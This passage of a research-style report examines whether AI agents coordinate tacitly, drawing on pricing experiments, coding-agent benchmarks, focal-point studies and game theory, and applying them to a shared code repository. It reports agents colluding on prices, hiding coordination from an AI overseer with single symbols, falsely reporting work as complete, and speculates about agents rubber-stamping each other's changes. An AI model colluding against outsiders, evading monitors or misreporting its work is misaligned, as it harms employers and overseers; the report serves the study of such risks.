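| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
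| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% interval | $381 to $521 | $385 to $919 |

A seller earns nothing from a high asking price until a buyer accepts it. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that sellers who could send messages made only about half as many trades as those who could not. The AI judge detected more coordination in the sessions with messages, even though the sellers had no clear financial benefit from it.

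*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, published on the online forum *LessWrong*, describes a similar experiment with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The instructions explained how to send messages but did not suggest what to use them for. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns to win trades. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the logs for illegality on a ten-point scale. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These scores depend on o3's judgement of the conversations and involve no comparison with a competitive price.

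When sellers could no longer message each other, some made arrangements with buyers instead. A seller running Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, which set the trade price at the midpoint, 52. The low asking price and high bid helped the pair trade with each other ahead of their rivals. A regulator watching for high asking prices would have missed this arrangement. The judge treated it as strong evidence of collusion, but a buyer and a seller who settle on a price may just be bargaining.

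Restricting sellers' messages seems to weaken coordination, but some sellers still try to coordinate. Agrawal and colleagues ran another version of their experiment in which an AI overseer read the messages and could limit them to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols such as "~" or "↓", which the researchers interpret as suggestions to hold or lower prices. Asking prices became less alike, and the average trade price fell to $86.24. But the sellers also knew they could lose their trading licences for colluding, so the shorter messages may explain only part of the fall.

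### Agreement about code

In all these markets, the agents can talk freely but choose only prices, quantities or bids. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents talk freely and also decide how to do the work. They gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from real software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code, using its own copy, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested whether both features worked.

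Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of edits clash and the software cannot combine them, but did not significantly raise the success rate.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of cases when an agent's opening message contained a plan, and in 51.5 per cent when it did not. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. In one failed task, the two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

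Line numbers serve some of the same purposes as the price scale in the pricing game. "Lines 100 to 104" means the same to both agents, and an edit outside that range is easy to identify when the two copies are merged. Language helped most with this part of the task, which already had numbered positions, and no such scale exists for what a feature should do.

Agents also failed to act on what they had discussed. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42 per cent to an agent that knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner were not carrying it out. They attributed another 32 per cent to promises that were broken or that the partner could not verify. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at a particular place in the code and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged version.

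These agents were told to work together, so the results show whether they can coordinate, not whether they would do so against anyone's wishes. The models also date from 2025. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, groups of agents built a game in a shared repository, and several newer models got most of their proposed changes merged. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Like the two firms that each gave up one product, they avoided a complicated negotiation by adopting a simple boundary.

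Quick mutual approval is also much easier than building two features that fit together. An agent could propose it in one sentence, and its partner could comply without understanding the code. The difficulty of the CooperBench tasks is therefore little reassurance that agents won't coordinate in ways that take less work than their assignments.

### Focal points

Agents may also reach the same choice without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term focal point for an option that parties pick because each expects the others to find it obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People do better because they favour numbers such as 1, 50 and 100, although 50 is no better than 37 under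 the rules.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether players can coordinate without a list of options. They asked people and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a positive number and nine other things. When the reward depended on matching, two independent copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for pairs of people. When any valid answer was acceptable, the figures were 58 and 14 per cent.

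The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of the models' answers when they could name any positive number, but 78.8 per cent when they had to match, so they were not merely repeating their favourite answers. Ballestero and colleagues set no upper limit on the numbers, yet the models narrowed the choice almost to a single option.

Focal points are less dependable when the obvious answer varies with culture. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models were competitive with people on one set, but people coordinated clearly better on the other. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which was a poor rule in this test because the researchers had shuffled the options. The same rule could work in a repository where every agent sees the files in the same order.

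In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work at the same time in a real repository. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work within the repository, called "mvp-game-loop". The match was unplanned, and nobody had given the agents a list of names. The chance that two agents picked at random from the 30 had both chosen that name was about 35 per cent.

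These agents had no reason to want the same name, and separate lines of work need different ones. The result shows a shared habit, helped by a shared model and starting point, not an attempt to coordinate. But the same kind of habit could let agents coordinate when they would benefit from it. If several agents tend to approve any change that passes its tests, they could begin approving each other's work quickly without exchanging messages or going through trial and error.

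Whether the habit would last depends on what an agent could gain by dropping it. Two people who have matched on the number 50 have no reason to switch, while a firm charging a high price can still profit by undercutting. A focal point can help firms settle on a particular price, but it does not remove the incentive to undercut. In the repository, an agent rewarded only for getting its own changes through gains little from reviewing others' work strictly. The agent whose employer mainly wants nothing to break has a better reason to start reviewing strictly.

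### The missing experiment

An open set of actions therefore most hinders the kind of learning used in the original Q-learning experiments. Those programs had to repeat the same few actions often enough to compare them, whether their high prices came from retaliation or from spontaneous coupling. Agents that can propose a plan in words, or that share a default, need much less repetition. An open set of actions may even help them coordinate, because they can choose an arrangement with a simple boundary that the designers did not anticipate.

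None of these experiments isolates the effect of leaving the possible actions open. The market experiments gave agents a reason to coordinate at others' expense but limited what they could do, while CooperBench allowed open-ended work but asked the agents to cooperate. Experiments on how conventions form can also restrict agents' actions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), for instance, agents must choose a letter from a given list, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch.

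A direct test could use the four companies' repository. One group of agents could only approve or reject each change, while a second could respond in any way its tools allowed. Both groups would have the same models, partners and rewards, and each would run once with comment threads and once without. If quick mutual approval appeared only in the first group, an open set of actions would be a barrier to coordination. If it also appeared in the second group, but only when agents could comment, the barrier would apply only to agents that cannot communicate.

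## Does coordination survive when partners change?

Agents in both of the original pricing experiments faced the same counterparts throughout, while agents in the shared repository change partners much more often. The threat of retaliation deters deviation less when the victim may be gone before it can respond. But the threat can still work if other agents retaliate in the victim's place, or if an agent's next partner knows how it behaved before.

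### How long a pairing has to last

In the simplified pricing game, a firm earns 10 a round when both firms price high, 6 when both compete, and 14 when it undercuts a high-priced rival. If the rival never changes, the threat of lasting competition deters undercutting when δ is at least 0.5.

Now suppose the pairing survives to the next round only with probability m. When it breaks up, both firms get new partners who know nothing of the past and start with a high price. Undercutting still brings in an extra 4 at once, but the loss of 4 a round that follows now stops when the pairing ends. The expected loss is

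4δm + 4(δm)² + 4(δm)³ + … = 4δm/(1 − δm)

This cancels the gain of 4 when δ × m is at least 0.5. Because δ and m are multiplied, the risk of losing a partner has the same effect as impatience. At δ = 0.9, m must be at least about 0.56, so pairings need to last only 2.25 rounds on average. At δ = 0.6, m must be at least about 0.83, or six rounds on average. If partners change every round, m is 0 and the threat disappears.

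This calculation assumes that former partners never meet again, or don't recognise each other if they do. In a small group whose members can identify one another, a firm can retaliate against the firms that undercut it. Suppose each firm meets one of k others at random every round and competes only against those that have undercut it. A firm that undercuts another then loses 4 in about one round in k, and the threat of retaliation deters undercutting if δ/(1 − δ) is at least k. With four firms, each has three possible partners, so δ must be at least 0.75. At δ = 0.9, the threat can deter undercutting with up to nine possible partners, even though the pairs are redrawn every round.

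### Punishment by strangers

Cooperation is possible in theory even when players cannot recognise each other. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, the general form of the pricing game. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience.

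*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes the strategy behind this result, which economists call contagion. Every player cooperates until it sees a defection in one of its own matches, then defects against everybody, including players who have never defected. Its partners then do the same, and defection spreads through the population until it reaches the player who started it.

For example, in a group of four firms with the payoffs above, firm A undercuts firm B. In the next round, A and B have a one-in-three chance of meeting again, in which case they compete. Otherwise, each meets one of the other two firms and undercuts it, and all four compete from then on. A may therefore earn 14 a second time before all four start competing, so contagion deters undercutting less than a permanent rival would. The minimum δ is about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a permanent pair. It is still lower than the 0.75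 needed for grudges, because the whole group ends up punishing A.

The threat of contagion becomes less credible in a large population. A player that has just seen its first defection may suspect that only one other player is defecting. Defecting too would gain it more now, but would also speed up a collapse in cooperation that will eventually hurt it. A patient player may therefore keep cooperating to slow the collapse, which makes the threat empty. Kandori avoided this by making the loss from cooperating with a defector so large that a player who expects to meet one would rather defect. Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. Under contagion, a single mistake is also enough to end cooperation permanently.

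*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) deals with both problems by making the punishment milder. In the main version, all players see the same random number after each round. If it is above a cut-off, everyone ignores past defections and cooperates again. Because the collapse of cooperation is now temporary, players have less reason to slow it down and are willing to join in the punishment. With the right cut-off, the punishment is just strong enough to deter the first defection.

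Ellison then showed that patient players can sustain cooperation without the shared number. They can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and never carry a punishment from one game to the next. Because the rounds of each game are far apart, players give later losses less weight, which softens the punishment much as an amnesty does. With the shared number, cooperation also survives accidental defections if these are rare and independent of one another.

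Coordination does not survive players who always defect. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Ellison's warning that contagion fails if even one player is "crazy" in this way. It then proves a much broader result for anonymous populations in which each member has the same small, independent chance of being a permanent defector. As the population grows, nearly everyone defects nearly all the time in every equilibrium, however patient the ordinary players are. An ordinary player that switches to permanent defection looks like one more permanent defector in a population that already has an uncertain number of them. The switch hardly changes how the others behave, so the player loses little by it. Among agents from many companies, it seems safe to expect a few that always defect because of a fault or an unusual instruction.

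Punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is also profitable for the punisher, because a firm that expects its rival to compete earns more by competing too. Pei contrasts this with a market in which buyers decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer who has met one dishonest seller gains nothing by distrusting the next one, who is probably honest, so simple contagion fails. More elaborate strategies that delay the punishment can still work if the population is large and patient. Code review is more like this market than like pricing, because an agent that turns strict after a bad experience takes on extra work and gets no immediate benefit.

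People do not seem to find the contagion strategy, even when it would work. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) had groups of 14 or 6 people play a prisoner's dilemma for points. Two cooperators earned 20 each, and two defectors earned 10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing, which is equivalent to a δ of 0.9. Some groups played in fixed pairs, and others changed partners at random after each round.

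The economists chose payoffs that allowed contagion to sustain full cooperation in groups of either size. The computer also showed everyone the random number that decided whether the game continued, so players could have used it as Ellison's amnesty signal. Players began with similar levels of cooperation under both arrangements. With experience, the fixed pairs learned to cooperate, while the randomly matched players quickly settled on defection. When a group that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs switched to random matching, cooperation broke down immediately. Smaller groups cooperated no more than larger ones. Cooperation among anonymous strangers is therefore possible in theory, but there is little reason to expect it.

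### One partner or several

Learning programs do not reason about contagion, so the effect of changing their partners has to be measured by experiment. In the most direct test, Arslan and colleagues compared learners that kept one partner with learners that changed partners. They registered their main hypotheses and analysis before the first run that counted toward the results.

Each agent combined a Q-learning table with a small language model, but the table set the prices. The table's preferred price always led the alternatives by too much for the language model to change the choice, so the main study is about simple learners, not language models.

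Four agents played in 16 two-firm markets at once, with the demand formula from Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Each run lasted 8,000 rounds, divided into episodes averaging about 50 rounds. In the fixed condition, each agent kept one partner for the whole run. In the reshuffled condition, the researchers drew new pairs at random after every episode. The researchers also varied whether agents could see their rivals' prices and whether they could send messages. The messages were nearly identical whatever the market was doing. The 40 runs formed 20 matched pairs, each with one fixed run and one reshuffled run.

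Keeping the same partner raised Δ by 0.27, averaged over training, and the difference was positive in all 20 pairs. This and the inconclusive test for punishment were the main registered results. The table below lists the main results for Δ. "Post hoc" means the researchers chose the analysis after seeing data, and "exploratory" means the experiment was not part of the registered plan.

| Comparison | Effect on Δ | 95% interval | Status |
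|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed against reshuffled, all conditions | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Registered |
| Same, rival's price visible, end of training | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | Post hoc |
| Same, rival's price hidden, end of training | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Post hoc |
| One permanent partner against full reshuffling, table-only learner | +0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | Exploratory |
| About three permanent partners against full reshuffling, table-only learner | +0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | Exploratory |

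When agents could see their rivals' prices, keeping the same partner seems mainly to have made prices rise sooner. In exploratory runs of a million rounds, learners whose partners were reshuffled also reached high prices, and the gap in Δ between them and learners with fixed partners shrank to 0.08 in one version and 0.22 in another.

When rivals' prices were hidden, the gap was still 0.59 and 0.77 after a million rounds, with the reshuffled learners at or slightly below the competitive level. Retaliation cannot explain this, because a program cannot respond to a price cut it does not observe. The high prices were also unstable in the economist's sense. From 80 per cent of the starting points tested, an agent with a lasting partner could have cut its price by four steps and earned more at once without provoking a response, but the programs had not learned to do so.

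A programming error produced the comparison between one partner and three. The researchers meant to give each agent one permanent partner, but the software drew a separate pairing for each market, so each agent had about three. These pairings lasted for the whole run, yet Δ was barely higher than with full reshuffling. The interval is too wide to show that three permanent partners have the same effect as constant reshuffling, but the result suggests that the number of partners matters more than how long each pairing lasts.

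In a further test, Arslan and colleagues redrew the pairs after only a quarter of episodes, so a pairing lasted at least 200 rounds on average. With visible prices, Δ still fell from 0.68 to 0.40, and redrawing the pairs more often made almost no further difference. The condition on δ × m cannot account for this fall, because the programs had a δ of 0.95 and m was above 0.99, which puts the product far above the minimum for a threat of retaliation to work.

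Spontaneous coupling could explain the result, since it depends on two learners experiencing the same sequence of events together. Alternatively, a learner with several partners may adapt to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of a single long-term partner. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right. They do show that the partner's identity matters, rather than some side effect of the reshuffling procedure, because the effect vanished when there were only two agents and reshuffling always returned the same partner.

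Arslan and colleagues also had language models set the price, again outside the registered plan. Four copies of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, played 500 rounds without training in the market. Each agent saw its own last 30 rounds, and agents in the reshuffled condition changed partners every round. When the prompt left out the rival's price, the smaller version of the model reached a Δ of 0.46 when partners stayed the same and 0.08 when they changed. The larger version reached 0.73 and 0.19. A repeat with the smaller version gave a similar gap.

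These gaps are less impressive than they look. Random pricing would produce a Δ of 0.38, so the smaller model did only slightly better than chance with a lasting partner. Most of the gap came from reshuffled agents pricing close to the competitive level, partly because their record was confusing. When they saw only their past rounds with the current partner, Δ rose from 0.04 to 0.25, closing about half the gap in the repeat experiment. An agent could also work out the hidden price from its own sales, so these runs do not rule out retaliation.

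Changing partners sometimes lowered language models' prices and sometimes had no effect, and the results varied across prompts and models. When the prompt included the rival's price, the gap for the smaller Qwen model was 0.22 in the first ten comparisons and 0.01 in the next ten. Two models from other developers, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, set high prices whether or not their partners changed.

### Partners from outside training

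A trained agent can learn to depend on habits that only its training partner shares. Two coding agents that always work together might learn that the word "minor" in a proposal means "approve this without reading it". The word would not have that effect on a third agent. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents with partners they did not train with. Arslan and colleagues trace the method to work such as *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), and describe failure with new partners as a familiar problem in multi-agent learning.

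Their own experiment included a registered test of this kind. After training, they froze the agents from the fixed condition and swapped their partners. Δ fell by 0.18 on average. The fall averaged 0.33 where agents could see each other's prices and 0.02 where they could not. The small fall makes sense because an agent that cannot see its rival's prices behaves the same way whoever it faces.

Meeting any stranger might have lowered profits, so the fall does not prove that the agents had adapted to one particular partner. To check, the researchers paired table-only learners with agents from separate runs. Learners that had kept the same partner throughout training lost 0.28, and those that had changed partners lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.26). Training with a small group of partners may therefore do little to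 prepare an agent for partners outside that group.

This weakens Calvano and colleagues' suggestion that firms could train their programs in simulated markets first. When real trading began, each program would face a rival it had not trained with, and some of the learned coordination might be lost.

Two companies' language-model coding agents, by contrast, have usually not been trained together, so they have no habits specific to each other to lose when partners change. Agents that run the same model may still share some habits, even if they have never interacted. To coordinate across many partners, such agents need information about how each partner has behaved before.

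### Records and gossip

Information about past conduct can make up for the lack of a lasting partner. Kandori's second main result is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with its conduct by fixed rules. Duffy and Ochs explain that if everyone knows who cheated, it no longer matters whether the cheater will meet the same victim again, because any later partner can refuse to cooperate. In the pricing example, a firm with a public record faces the original condition, δ of at least 0.5, even if it never meets the same rival twice.

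Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip could provide such a record for language-model agents. One test was a donation game in which agents meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Both agents then switch roles for their next round, with new partners, and no pair meets twice. The recipient can never repay the donor, so an agent that cares only about itself has no reason to give unless its next partner knows what it did.

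If donors help only those who have never refused to give, an agent that refuses saves c now but loses b in the next round, when it is due to receive. Giving is worthwhile when δ × b is at least c, so δ must be at least c/b. If the donor gives up 2 and the recipient gains 5, δ must be at least 0.4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same condition is sufficient when nobody sees other pairs' choices but recipients report them publicly, because truthful reports replace direct observation. The game must also have no known last round. If it had one, a donor would gain nothing from a good reputation in that round and would refuse, which would remove the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first.

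The proof shows only that cooperation can last. If every donor ignores the reports, everyone refusing is also stable. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave agents based on eight language models a way to gossip. After each encounter, the agent that had observed the other's action sent the whole group a message in one of five tones, from praise to strong criticism. Agents could read all past messages before deciding what to do.

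Agents consistently cooperated more with gossip than the same agents did without it. Agents that kept refusing to give gradually lost their partners' help. False reports did not destroy cooperation, because agents could compare them with their own experience. A good-or-bad label could not fully replace the written messages.

Models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated when a reputation made cooperation worthwhile and held back when it did not. Ordinary chat models often gave even when they had nothing to gain. The reasoning models' cooperation thus depended more on the record, and they would probably be quicker to use a record for an arrangement that harmed outsiders, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Giving in their game benefits the group and harms nobody, and they designed the gossip system to encourage it. The experiment therefore does not show whether agents would set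 up such a system on their own.

In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, giving randomly matched people information about their current partner's past actions or payoffs did little to increase cooperation. The language models may have had an advantage over these participants. In a sample of reasoning that Zhu and colleagues print, an agent justifies its donation by citing "Subgame Perfect Equilibrium", a term from game theory, so it apparently knew the textbook solution, which most people in a laboratory don't know.

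Cooperation can also fail in large groups even when members can identify one another and reward or punish particular individuals. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that if some members never contribute to a shared good, voluntary contributions fail in a large population, even when the others can direct payments to those who do contribute.

The agents in the four companies' repository form a small group, and the repository keeps a public record by design. Every proposal and review carries a name and a time, so an agent could look up how quickly a newcomer had approved other agents' changes and treat it accordingly. Quick mutual approval could then spread to partners who had never worked together, but only if agents consult the history for this purpose and the name remains a reliable guide to behaviour. A company can replace the model behind an account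 overnight and keep the account's good reputation. The companies can also read the history, and they could easily find a run of long, complicated changes approved within seconds.

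## Does it survive when conditions shift and breaches are hard to see?

In the baseline pricing experiments, demand never changed, so slow learners had time to find a strategy, and a firm that held its price but lost profit could be sure that its rival had cut. But in the shared repository, code, deadlines and requirements change daily, and work fails for many reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. Shifting conditions are a serious obstacle for programs that learn by trial and error, but a much smaller one for language models. Unclear breaches, however, are a problem for any agent that relies on retaliation.

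### Time to learn

An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of producing each result. Q-learning depends on this because each cell of its table averages the results of many visits. If demand shifts between visits, the cell mixes results from two different markets. The program identifies situations only by past prices, so it cannot separate outdated results from current ones.

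Filling the table also takes a long time. In the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, random experimentation alone gave each of the 3,375 cells about 20 visits. The program updates one cell per round, so this takes at least 67,500 rounds. If each round were a code review, at ten reviews a day it would take more than 18 years. The rival is learning too, and its experiments keep changing what each price earns. A proof guarantees that Q-learning eventually finds the best strategy under certain conditions, but only for a single learner in a stationary environment. Calvano and colleagues' programs settled down only once both had almost stopped experimenting.

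The economists also let one firm enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. This hindered collusion more than any of their other extensions. Δ fell below 0.60, punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Both programs played a best reply to each other in fewer than 10 per cent of sessions, compared with about half in the baseline. The firm still came and went with fixed odds, however, and the programs could see whether it was there. A permanent change in demand, such as one caused by a new product, would be harder to handle because it would make the programs' old estimates wrong.

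Programs recover from a change faster than they first learned. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new rivals, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose most of the way back in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that can still be tens of thousands of rounds.

This limit largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained before the experiment starts. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller in a market, it priced almost perfectly within 100 rounds, and from then on it earned 99 per cent of the best possible profit in 96 per cent of rounds. The researchers also ran their two-firm experiment with random demand, and warned the models in the instructions that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices and profits again stayed above the competitive level. This was a mild test, since the random changes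 in demand alter a firm's sales by only 5 or 6 per cent at the monopoly price.

Slow learning is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the pricing results as a guide to general-purpose agents. Den Boer and colleagues' objection that collusion takes too long to matter applies to Q-learning, but not to a model that knows about price wars before the first round. Such a model still has to learn how its particular partner behaves, and Fish and colleagues' agents had 300 rounds of the same game to do so.

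### Noticing a breach

In the simplified pricing game, undercutting brings in an extra 4 at once and costs 4 in every later round. This assumes that the rival always notices. Suppose instead that it notices with probability q, and that both firms carry on charging the high price if it does not. The expected later loss is then

q × 4δ/(1 − δ)

This is at least as large as the gain of 4 when

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

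At δ = 0.9, q must be at least about 0.11, so the threat works even if the rival misses eight breaches out of nine. The minimum rises to about 0.67 at δ = 0.6, and at δ = 0.5 the rival must notice every breach.

Patient agents can thus tolerate poor visibility as long as they never blame an innocent partner. Now suppose that in each round without a breach, there is a probability f that something looks like one and sets off permanent competition. The condition becomes

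q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f

False alarms weaken the deterrent against cheating in two ways. A firm that cooperates already runs a risk f of a price war, so a breach raises that risk only by q − f. Cooperation is also worth less if it is likely to collapse anyway, so a firm has less to lose by cheating.

With δ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the minimum q rises from 0.11 to 0.31. The value of cooperation falls from 100 to about 81, even if nobody cheats, while competing from the start is worth 60. Shorter price wars do less damage but deter cheating less. If each war lasts five rounds, cooperation is worth about 89, but the minimum q rises to 0.47, so the firms must notice at least 47 per cent of breaches.

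### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents a theory of collusion built around false alarms, when low demand looks like cheating. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. A low price could therefore mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand was low.

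The firms restrict their output until the price falls below an agreed level, the trigger price. They then fight a price war for a fixed number of rounds before restricting output again. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The scheme is stable when these two effects balance at the restricted output.

When the threat of a price war deters every firm from cheating, wars start only because demand was weak, and all the firms know this. They fight anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would have reason to overproduce and blame weak demand. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week and a war lasts ten weeks. The firms then fight about once a year and spend a fifth of their time at war. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the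 1880s. Repeated price wars are therefore compatible with a cartel that works as intended.

The model describes a much simpler setting than the repository. Green and Porter assumed a stable industry in which every firm watches the same public price and can change only its output, so no firm can single out a suspected cheat. They also thought it natural to assume that the firms had explicitly agreed on the scheme, because it is complex and needs close coordination.

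### Learning to punish on weak evidence

Simple programs can nevertheless learn something similar without any agreement. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the original Q-learning experiment by the same four economists, tested this with two programs that each chose one of 15 output levels. The price was a demand level minus their combined output. The demand level was 290 or 310 with equal probability, and each program remembered only the last price.

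If a program produced 80 units and the price was 130, its rival could have produced 80 units while demand was low or 100 while demand was high, and the program had no way to distinguish the two cases. In another version, demand varied among five levels between 250 and 350. The profit gains were as follows.

| Δ after learning | Steady demand | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program sees the rival's output | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
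| Program sees only the market price | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With steady demand, a program can work out its rival's output from the price, and programs that saw only the price did slightly better, perhaps because they had fewer cells to fill. Calzolari and colleagues allowed for this advantage and estimated that hidden conduct lowered Δ by about 0.09 when shocks were small. The same calculation gives nearly 0.18 for large shocks. That figure is rougher because the large-shock runs used a longer list of outputs while the steady-demand figures stayed the same.

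The programs raised their output after a low price, whether a rival or weak demand had caused it. They remembered only one round, so they could not count how long a price war had lasted. Instead, they learned to punish a very low price harshly and a slightly low price mildly, so each round of punishment raised the price a little and made the next round gentler. When the economists forced one program to overproduce, the other punished it less if demand was high, because the price could also have resulted from a fall in demand. Under large shocks, the programs hardly reacted to changes among higher prices and punished only large falls.

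Retaliation can therefore work even when conduct is hidden. But the result comes from identical programs that had hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a market with fixed odds, so it is weak evidence about agents that meet a few dozen times while the work changes.

There is less evidence on language models because pricing experiments with them usually make breaches easy to see. Fish and colleagues' agents saw their rival's exact price even when demand was random. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each of four agents sees all four prices from the last 20 rounds. Arslan and colleagues hid the rival's price from some language models, but demand was steady, so those agents could work it out from their own sales.

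### When undercutting pays most

Changes in demand can also weaken coordination when everyone sees them coming. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) argues that firms are often most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. Suppose demand in the simplified game doubles for one round and then returns to normal. Undercutting during the boom brings in an extra 8, while the later losses are still 4 a round. At δ = 0.6, those losses are worth 6 today, enough to deter undercutting in an ordinary round but not in the boom.

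The firms can keep cooperating if they lower their price during the boom until undercutting is no longer profitable. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they do this without punishing each other, because every firm can see how strong demand is. In Green and Porter's model, price wars break out because firms cannot see how strong demand is. Economists have cited the American railways of the 1880s in support of both theories, which suggests that it is hard to identify the cause of a price war from market records alone.

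Q-learning programs can behave as Rotemberg and Saloner predicted. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), programs with a medium discount factor kept prices relatively high when demand was weak and cut them almost to the competitive level when demand was strong.

In the repository, the nearest equivalent to a boom is a release deadline. On an ordinary day, an agent may lose little by approving a change without reading it. Just before a release, a faulty change could stop its employer's payments, so the agent has more reason to review strictly. Quick mutual approval might therefore lapse when it would be most dangerous. But the deadline also makes each agent keener to get its own changes through, which could instead encourage quick mutual approval.

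### A failed build

Suppose two of the four companies' agents have slipped into quickly approving each other's changes. One submits a change and the build, the automatic process that assembles and tests the code, fails. The other agent may have sabotaged the change by adding a test it was bound to fail, or may have made an honest mistake in its own code. Or a bank may have changed its data format, so code that worked yesterday no longer meets the requirements.

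An agent that retaliates after every failed build will often punish innocent partners. If innocent failures occur in 20 per cent of rounds and δ = 0.9, the agent must respond to at least 51 per cent of real breaches to sustain the pattern, according to the formula with false alarms. If innocent failures exceed about 44 per cent, retaliation cannot sustain the pattern even if the agent notices every breach. At δ = 0.6, that limit falls to about 17 per cent. These figures assume the pricing game's payoffs and permanent punishment, so they only illustrate how quickly false alarms can undermine a threat.

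Some kinds of coordination do not depend on detecting breaches. If several agents tend to approve whatever passes its tests, an unexplained failure gives them no reason to stop. Arslan and colleagues' learning programs also reached high prices when they kept the same partner but could not see its prices. But noise can also disrupt coordination that does not rely on threats, as when Hansen and colleagues' programs priced competitively when their profits varied a lot by chance.

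The repository also provides much better evidence than a market price. It records who changed each line and when, and an agent can rerun the tests on earlier versions to find where the failure began. By halving the range each time, it can find one faulty change among 16 in four runs. It can then retaliate against only the agent responsible, which the firms in Green and Porter's model could not do. If a new data format caused the failure, the agent may find that in the record and not retaliate at all. Complete logs can therefore both raise q and lower f.

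Logs are less useful for judging motives. A stricter test looks the same whether an agent added it to protect its employer's database or to obstruct a partner, and the agent's own explanation may be false. Better information can also make coordination harder. Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar, in *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, modelled firms that receive imprecise signals about customers' preferences. More precise signals made collusion easier to sustain up to a point, and harder beyond it.

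Agents also have to use the evidence they have. In many failed CooperBench runs, agents ignored what their partners told them openly. Such agents may not search weeks of logs for signs of a breach.

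## Does it matter whether the agents are alike?

Agents can be alike in two ways. They can be in the same position, with equal costs, goals and information, or they can share a decision process, with the same algorithm or language model choosing their actions. The agents in the original pricing experiments were alike in both ways, but general-purpose agents often share only the decision process. In the repository, for example, the four companies give their agents different goals but may all rent them from the same model provider.

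In the experiments, unequal positions among the agents tend to lower prices, while the effect of mixing decision processes depends on which ones are combined. A shared process also matters because copies of a model tend to make the same choice, whether or not it benefits them.

### Unequal positions

In the simplified pricing game, each firm has to meet the minimum δ of 0.5 separately. If one firm's δ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.3, the second firm undercuts however patient the first one is. Unequal information has a less direct effect, because a firm that cannot see its rival's prices may fail to punish a cut, which gives the better-informed rival more reason to undercut.

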